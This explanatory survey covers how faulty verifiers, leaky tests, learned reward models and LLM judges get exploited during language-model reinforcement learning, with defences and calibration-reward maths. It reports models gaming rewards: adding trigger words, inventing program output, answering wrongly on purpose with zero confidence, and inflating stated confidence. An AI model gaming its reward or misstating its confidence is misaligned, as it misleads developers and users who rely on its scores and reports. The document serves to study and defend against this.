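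One reply is to give people better ways to judge, such as more sensors, more time or AI assistants. Christiano and his co-authors agree that this helps, but argue that a capable system might still know things that even well-equipped people can't check, and that a reporter could learn to simulate a person with an assistant. Another reply is that honesty should be easier to learn, because the system already represents the truth, while simulating a person takes extra work. Developers could encourage honesty by penalising complicated or slow reporters. Christiano and his co-authors answer that the system might represent the world in terms very unlike ours, which could make honest translation harder than simulating a person.

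They reject a training strategy if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails, so their argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely that is. Some later experiments are encouraging. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from OpenAI, found that strong language models trained on a weaker model's labels usually became more accurate than the weaker model, so they weren't copying all its mistakes. Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose trained models to answer wrongly whenever a particular name appeared in the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), they report that simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations could usually recover the right answer. But they could train those classifiers on questions with known answers, and the vault's owners don't have known answers for the hardest cases.

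AI weather models can learn the peculiarities of the dataset used to evaluate them. In Wessel and colleagues' comparison, the models that did better against the European Centre's high-resolution data than against the ERA5 reconstruction had been fine-tuned on the high-resolution data. A version of the GenCast model trained on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based system when scored against ERA5, but was the worst model tested when scored against the high-resolution data. Each model had learned the features of its own dataset as well as the weather. Some of those features may be real, since the high-resolution data shows temperature differences in mountains that ERA5 smooths out.

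### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues studied exploitable errors by adding known faults to a perfect verifier. Their models learned to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where the researchers could check every answer during training.

False negatives mostly slowed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the model stopped using the format and eventually did about as well as a model trained with a perfect verifier. When it rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese, according to Gupta and Joshi.

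False positives did more damage, and the amount varied widely. With a perfect verifier, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the verifier also accepted any answer containing a certain polite opening word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When it instead accepted any answer containing a certain word associated with computer code, accuracy fell to 0.6%.

Egashira and colleagues read the models' answers to find out why. In the first case, the model put the polite word in front of its normal working. Once nearly every answer contained the word, they all earned the same reward and the model had nothing more to learn from. In the second case, the word itself did no harm, but along with it the model began writing something that looked like a program and inventing the program's output instead of doing the arithmetic.

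Both verifiers accepted every correct answer, so a correct answer earned the same reward as one with the special word. But a model can't guarantee that its answer is correct. If 60% of its answers without the word are correct, those answers earn 0.6 on average, while an answer with the word always earns 1.

How far accuracy fell depended on how often the starting model used the word and how far above average those answers scored. Gupta and Joshi report that the model didn't exploit a word that worked only half the time. We would expect this once honest attempts succeed more than half the time.

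The average error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides made more errors but caused only a plateau. A likely reason is that a model unsure of the exact sum does best by aiming for the middle of the accepted range, which is the right answer only when the verifier accepts near misses on both sides.

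### Leaky tests for computer programs

Planted errors show what can happen, but they may be easier to exploit than those in ordinary datasets. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the tests that come with MBPP, a widely used set of short programming tasks. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the analysis plan before the data existed.

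The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks. Five runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and five rewarded programs that passed a newer set with about 105 tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything else was the same.

Models trained with the original tests received 8.37 points more reward than the stricter tests would have given them. But on new tasks, models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Zhang had decided in advance to treat any difference below 1.5 points as unimportant. The final scores also came from the stricter tests, which if anything should have favoured the models trained with them.

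The policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests didn't grow after the first few steps, even in a run twice as long, and the untrained model was already making the same mistakes. The covariance formula suggests why the weak tests did so little damage. Weak tests for different tasks accept different bugs, so rewarding those bugs pushes the model in different directions, whereas a special word that works on every question pushes it the same way each time.

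The stricter tests also overstated how many wrong programs were rewarded. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that these tests rejected and found that only 48% were wrong. The rest failed because of problems with the tests. For two other small models, the shares of wrong programs were 45% and 63%. All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so the results don't rule out that a larger model, or one trained for much longer, would find and exploit gaps in the tests used for reward.

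### When reward scores rise and quality falls

Learned reward models are a harder case, because their mistakes often follow features that a policy can reproduce on any question. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, show the effect without training a policy. They generated *N* random programs in a language with six instructions and kept the highest-scoring one. One evaluator ran each program and measured how often it gave the right output. The other was a simple model that predicted that rate from which instructions the program contained.

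A single random program was right on about 8% of inputs. Running 2,048 programs and choosing the best raised this to 83%. When the learned evaluator chose instead, accuracy rose until there were about 512 candidates, then fell to 10% at 2,048, while the evaluator's scores kept rising.

Random error can't cause such a fall. Suppose true quality and the evaluator's score each have a standard normal distribution, are jointly normal, and have a correlation of ρ. The expected quality of the chosen program is then

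ρ × E[highest of *N* scores].

For any positive ρ, this keeps rising with *N*, but more slowly than with a perfect evaluator. Quality falls only if the highest scores go disproportionately to programs that the evaluator overrates. In a larger programming language, Reddy M and Karmakar found that quality levelled off instead of falling.

They also tested language-model judges on ordinary programming tasks. Asking another model to write answers that would fool the judge didn't raise the judge's scores. But picking the highest-scoring answers from a set of honest attempts could produce a gap of 0.53 between the judge's score and the true result. A policy's score can therefore be misleading even if none of its answers were written to fool the judge.

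In a small experiment, a model trained with GRPO against a fixed reward model scored higher while the reward from actually running its programs fell by 90%. Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures elsewhere. One model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when it was trained against a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps. In another study of such a reward model, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased the answers. Huang and others found in 2025 that the scores of a fine-tuned language-model judge diverged from the true reward after about 450 steps, while a verifier that classified answers directly resisted exploitation.

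Some language-model judges have accepted answers with no useful content. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, 94% of a policy's outputs ended up with no useful content, and that in another, five of ten runs collapsed. But when researchers planted eight biases in judges, policies exploited only six, after between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

A better judge can make the problem harder to detect without solving it. Policies trained against judges that reason step by step seemed to improve, but their outputs also received undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge that the researchers used to measure quality.

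### Checking against the truth during training

The most direct remedy is to use a trusted evaluator for some of the training. Gupta and Joshi report that when they used the perfect verifier on every tenth step in the arithmetic experiments, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the special word.

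A rough calculation suggests why so many checks were necessary. Let λ be the share of steps with the perfect verifier and *s* the success rate of honest attempts. A wrong answer with the special word earns 1 − λ on average, while an honest attempt earns *s* with either verifier. Honest attempts therefore do better only if

s > 1 − λ.

With checks on a tenth of the steps, honest attempts must succeed more than 90% of the time, but the model reached only 85.6% with a perfect verifier. Checking half the steps lowers the required success rate to 50%. Checks should therefore start before the policy learns a bad habit, but even frequent checks may not be enough on tasks where honest attempts rarely succeed.

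Developers can also use the trusted results to update the evaluator. Reddy M and Karmakar repeatedly refitted their reward model using the true results for a 10% stream of programs. The final true reward was six times as high as with the fixed model, and higher than when a language-model judge supplied the same number of labels. Only 10% of the initial true reward remained with the fixed model, so if both runs started from the same level, the refitted model kept about 60% and still lost about 40%.

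Adjusting the scores to be right on average can leave the answers in the same order, so the same answer still scores highest. The evaluator has to learn from the new labels which kinds of answer it overrates.

### Retraining judges and repairing tests

Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained a judge on examples of its own mistakes. During later training, the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses that occurred with the original judge recurred. But a new search for weaknesses found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. A developer would therefore probably have to repeat the retraining as the policy changed.

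Some loopholes are easier to close. In a logic task, the checker tested only whether a proposed rule gave the right labels, and models learned to list the labels without finding a rule. A checker that also tested the rule on a disguised version of the problem kept the reward close to the true score. Another project strengthened the graders for tasks in which AI agents use software tools, which cut exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the success rate.

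Repairs to an evaluator can introduce new errors. When researchers asked language models to write better tests for programming tasks, 62% of the new tests wrongly rejected the reference solution. In the same study, an automated process that ran each repair before accepting it fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

### Measuring errors on the policy's own answers

A simple audit before training can show where false positives are likely to earn reward. Zhang generated 16 programs per task from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. Tasks with higher counts tended to be the ones where false positives later earned more reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The audit worked because the policy kept making the same kinds of mistakes.

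It can't be relied on when the policy changes more. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of a weak model's mistakes but only 17% of a strong model's. In the made-up example at the start of this section, the phrase appears in only 1% of wrong answers before training, so a small audit could easily miss it. Once *k* has fallen to 0.05, 16% of the answers that the verifier accepts are wrong, and a random check of 30 accepted answers would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one mistake.

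Labels for the policy's current answers are also more useful for repairing the evaluator. In Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, they were about ten times as efficient as labels for random programs, because they covered the answers the evaluator was overrating at the time.

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, with a trusted score alongside the training reward. They found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. A developer who relies on any of these defences should therefore keep checking new answers with a method that isn't used to train the policy.

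## What does a model's stated confidence mean when its grader is faulty?

Developers can ask a language model to state how likely its answer is to be right, so that people know which answers to check. A reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one does not train the model to state this accurately, because the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence. It also doesn't penalize guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that, under this kind of marking, saying "I don't know" always has a lower expected score than the best guess. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on correctness alone raised its average confidence on a set of competition problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made it more overconfident.

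A calibration reward adds a proper scoring rule for the stated confidence, so the model does best to state the chance that the grader will accept its answer.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Let *z* be the grader's mark, 1 or 0, and *q* the confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues use the reward

z − (q − z)²,

which is 2q − q² for an accepted answer and −q² for a rejected one. (*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses the same reward in this expanded form.) An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is accepted and −0.81 if it isn't. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

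Suppose the grader is perfect and the answer is right with probability *p*. The expected reward is then

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

This formula shows both parts of Damani and colleagues' theorem. First, the best confidence to state is *p*, whatever the answer. Second, a model that states *p* scores *p*² on average, so it does best to give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average, and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09.

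The penalty alone would not have the second property, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They separately trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy and the *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and the share of answers marked correct in each bin.

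| Training and test | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, calibration reward | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The model trained on correctness wasn't trained to state a confidence, so this comparison favours the calibration reward. Adding a separate classifier, trained to predict whether that model's answers were right, cut the model's calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets. The calibration reward was still slightly better, and it doesn't need a second model. Asking the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

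### Which rewards keep the model trying

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which other rewards have both properties. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Honesty is a best choice if

f′(q)/(1 − q) = −g′(q)/q ≥ 0.

An honest model with a probability *p* of being right then earns V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p)g(p). When we differentiate, the terms containing f′ and g′ cancel, leaving V′(p) = f(p) − g(p). A better answer is therefore worth at least as much as a worse one if a right answer never earns less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since *f* never falls as confidence rises and *g* never rises, we only need to check this at zero confidence.

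If a developer multiplies the Brier penalty by *k*, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so *k* can't be more than 1 without rewarding the wrong answer more. With *k* = 2, an honest model whose best answer has probability *p* of being right earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when *p* is below one half. The model then does better to answer wrongly on purpose and state zero confidence. With the logarithmic rule and a correctness reward of 1, the same is true whenever *p* is below about 0.65.

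Tan and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-3B. On the hardest questions in their version of HotpotQA, accuracy was 21.0% with the correctness reward, 20.3% with *k* = 1 and 9.6% with *k* = 2. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, *k* = 2 reduced accuracy almost to zero. Some models trained with such rewards answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. But *k* = 2 made little difference on another mathematics dataset, so models don't always learn to exploit the reward.

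Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training either. One reward that met them all lowered accuracy on the easiest DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%.

Under some published rewards, stating honest confidence doesn't earn the best expected score even when the grader is perfect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is a weighted average of the answer's own mark and the mean mark of all the sampled answers to the question. Suppose the two weights are equal, the group of sampled answers is large, and 70% of them are right. If the model can't tell which of its answers are right, the target is 0.85 with probability 0.7 and 0.35 with probability 0.3. Stating the target's median minimises the expected absolute difference, so the model does best to state 85%, even though its answers are right 70% of the time.

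Tan and colleagues also connect confidence rewards to a quiz in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*), and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. Suppose *t* is drawn at random from the density 2(1 − *t*), and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above *t*. Its score, averaged over *t*, is then Damani and colleagues' reward.

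### Random grading errors

If the grader makes random errors, *r* = *a* + *Jp* replaces *p* in the expected reward, which becomes

r² − (q − r)².

The best confidence is *r*, as it is for a forecaster, and the answer is worth r². If *J* is positive, the grader's errors don't change which answer is best, but they do make the confidence wrong. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10, the model scores best by stating 64.5% for an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

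A developer who measures calibration with the same grader used in training won't notice the grader's errors. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, define calibration in terms of the verifier's marks, so a model that states 64.5% for answers accepted 64.5% of the time counts as perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues used exact string matching both to train and to test on HotpotQA, so their calibration error of 0.03 shows that the model learned to predict the string match. If string matching rejected 10% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, a measured accuracy of 62% would mean that 69% of the answers were right, and the model's confidence would be about seven points too low.

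Faulty grading also does more damage to rewards that already encourage giving up. Suppose the grader rejects 30% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, so that *r* = 0.7*p*. With *k* = 2, giving up is the better choice whenever *r* is below 0.5, which now means whenever *p* is below 0.71. In the quiz with *t* = 0.75, the model should never answer, because even an answer that is certain to be right has only a 70% chance of being accepted.

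To make honesty best again, the developer can apply forward correction and score a + Jq instead of *q*:

z − (a + Jq − z)².

The expected reward is r² − J²(q − p)², so the best confidence is *p* and the choice of answer doesn't change. Unlike the same kind of correction to a plain 0-or-1 reward, this one changes which stated confidence is best for the model, so the developer needs reasonably accurate error rates. The correction also slightly weakens the incentive to state *p*. With *J* = 0.85, overstating confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.029 instead of 0.04.

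She could instead train without a correction and convert each stated confidence with (q − a)/J, which turns 64.5% back into 70%. Averaging the marks of many answers to the same question, as some methods do, can't replace this conversion, because it reduces the effect of luck but the average still settles at *r*.

### What remains untested

These results about faulty graders are predictions. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model with a calibration reward while varying the grader's error rates. Tan and colleagues list as a limitation that noise in the evaluation may carry over into confidence estimates. Damani and colleagues found that grading errors could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which are easier to check. Cai and colleagues flipped marks at known rates, but they measured how often the models solved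 problems, not how confident the models were.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) comes close to testing the effect of wrong answer keys. It replaced some reference answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong references in mathematics and science, while Llama models got worse at 50%. On mathematics, Llama received almost the same reward during training regardless of how many references were wrong, which suggests that it was learning the wrong answers. If such a model were trained with a calibration reward, we would expect it to state high confidence in those wrong answers.

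A real model may also fail to reach the best confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can reinforce only the confidence values a model produces. Fan and colleagues found that models effectively used fewer than ten values, even after training with a calibration reward. Suppose a model uses only 50%, 80% and 95%. Under the Brier penalty, the best of these is the one closest to *r*. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, that is 80% with a perfect grader but 50% with a noisy grader that lowers *r* to 0.645. A small amount of noise can therefore change the stated confidence a lot or not at all.

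Two methods avoid this. Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens in the model's vocabulary and use their relative probability as the confidence, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune the model on a Brier penalty averaged over every percentage it might state, weighted by the probability it gives to each. They prove that the penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its chance of being right. The fine-tuning cut the average calibration error over five datasets from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model and from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model. Both methods still learn from the grader's marks, so with a faulty grader they should give a more precise estimate of *r*, not of *p*.

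### When the wrong answer is more likely to pass

Answer-dependent errors can change the answer as well as the confidence. Suppose a model can give answer A, which is right with probability 0.7, or answer B, which is right with probability 0.3. The grader usually has *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10, so it accepts A with probability 0.645. But B is written in a style that raises the false positive rate to 0.6, so the grader accepts it with probability

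0.6 + (1 − 0.6 − 0.10) × 0.3 = 0.69.

The expected reward is 0.645² = 0.416 for A and 0.69² = 0.476 for B. The model therefore does best by answering B with 69% confidence, although B is right only 30% of the time. A plain correctness reward would also favour B, but the calibration reward is worse in one respect, because people have been told they can rely on the stated confidence.

This kind of error is realistic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites evidence that language-model judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

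The table shows what each correction would do. For backward correction, the developer writes the reward as 2qz − q², which is equivalent when *z* is 0 or 1, and then replaces *z* with the corrected label (z − a)/J.

| Grader and correction | Confidence in A | Value of A | Confidence in B | Value of B | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 70% | 0.490 | 30% | 0.090 | A |
| Random errors only, no correction | 64.5% | 0.416 | 30.5% | 0.093 | A |
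| Favours B's style, no correction | 64.5% | 0.416 | 69% | 0.476 | B |
| Favours B's style, forward with the usual rates | 70% | 0.416 | 75% | 0.476 | B |
| Favours B's style, forward with each answer's own rates | 70% | 0.416 | 30% | 0.476 | B |
| Favours B's style, backward with each answer's own rates | 70% | 0.490 | 30% | 0.090 | A |

Forward correction with the usual rates raises the confidence in B from 69% to 75%, because it assumes that the grader is stricter with B than it is. With the right rates for each answer, forward correction makes the stated confidence accurate, but the model still scores better by choosing B. It would then give the worse answer and report that it is probably wrong. Only backward correction with each answer's own rates corrects both the confidence and the choice of answer, and a developer who knew those rates could probably fix the grader instead.

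Confidences can be checked without a grader. If A and B can't both be right, the confidences in them shouldn't add up to more than 100%, but here they add up to 133.5%. In a similar check, Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA and often above it on unfamiliar datasets. A total above 100% shows that the confidences are inflated, but the cause could be ordinary overconfidence rather than the grader.

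### Graders that prefer confident wording

A grader can also respond to the confidence itself. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When an answer is wrong, a good reward model should prefer the version that admits doubt, but all five preferred the direct version. When the right answer expressed doubt, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues credit Leng and others with discovering this bias.

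They reduced the bias without retraining the reward models:

1. They collected a reward model's internal activations for answers with and without the expression of doubt.
2. They subtracted one average from the other to find the direction that represents doubt.
3. They removed that direction from the activations before the model calculated its reward.

This made all five models more likely to accept hedged answers. They then preferred direct answers when they could tell right answers from wrong ones, and hedged answers when they couldn't. The same method worked poorly for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user.

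With a calibration reward, this kind of bias would push stated confidence above even the acceptance probability. Suppose an answer is right half the time and the grader accepts it with probability 0.4 + 0.2q, so that more confident answers pass more often. The expected reward is

2q(0.4 + 0.2q) − q² = 0.8q − 0.6q²,

which is highest at q = 0.67. The model should state 67%, although the grader accepts the answer only 53% of the time. If the acceptance probability were 0.25 + 0.5q, the model should always state 100%. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) has a more general result about how far reports inflate when something disturbs a proper scoring rule.

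The simplest defence is to hide the confidence from the grader. When Damani and colleagues used a language model to grade answers in their tests, they showed it only the question, the reference answer and the tested model's final answer. This wouldn't stop confident wording from influencing a grader that has to read a long answer in full.

### Judges that give probabilities

A grader can also give a probability instead of a yes or a no. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge, built by their employer FuturixAI, that estimates the probability that an answer is right without seeing the reference answer. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept the judge fixed and used its probability as the reward. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH500 after 100 training steps.

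| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same language model | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The judge worked as well as the answer key as a source of reward, and the random-reward result shows that not just any reward would have worked. The judge's calibration error on the policy's own answers was 0.074, versus 0.141 for the ordinary judge. The average reward it gave stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so there was no sign that the policy was exploiting it.

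But the results don't show that calibration caused the gain. The ordinary judge was only 1.3 points behind, which Agnihotri and Kapoor accept could be chance. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so a judge that scores them all too high by the same amount gives the same updates as a calibrated one. Ranking right answers above wrong ones matters more, and FuturixAI's judge was better at that too. All the results come from one training run per reward, on one small model and only in mathematics.

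The judge was less reliable on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong, using a version of the reward that also gave credit for correct steps before the first error. Accuracy on MATH500 was 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training used the answer key, though the difference could be due to chance. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. Right answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with a gap of 1 under the answer key.

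Agnihotri and Kapoor didn't ask the policy to state its own confidence. If a developer replaced *z* in the calibration reward with this judge's probability, the policy would earn the highest expected reward by stating the judge's expected probability, given the information available to the policy. Its stated confidence on the hard problems would therefore average 28% instead of 17%. Training with a judge that is calibrated over all problems can still make a model overconfident on the hard ones, where people most need a warning.

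The reward can also use the policy's own probabilities. Gupta and Joshi describe RLPR, which rewards the average probability the policy gives to the tokens of the reference answer. On general questions, this reward ranked right answers above wrong ones about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model-based one. It still gives too little credit to right answers worded differently from the reference, and it can't be used without a reference.

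Recalibrating a judge for a new kind of problem takes fairly few labelled examples. On programming tasks, when FuturixAI's unadjusted judge gave a probability above 0.9, the program was right only 74% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model that reads code without running it can't detect every case in which the code will fail. Adjusting the judge with 100 labelled programs reduced its calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. They propose doing the same with about a hundred hard mathematics answers, but haven't tried it.
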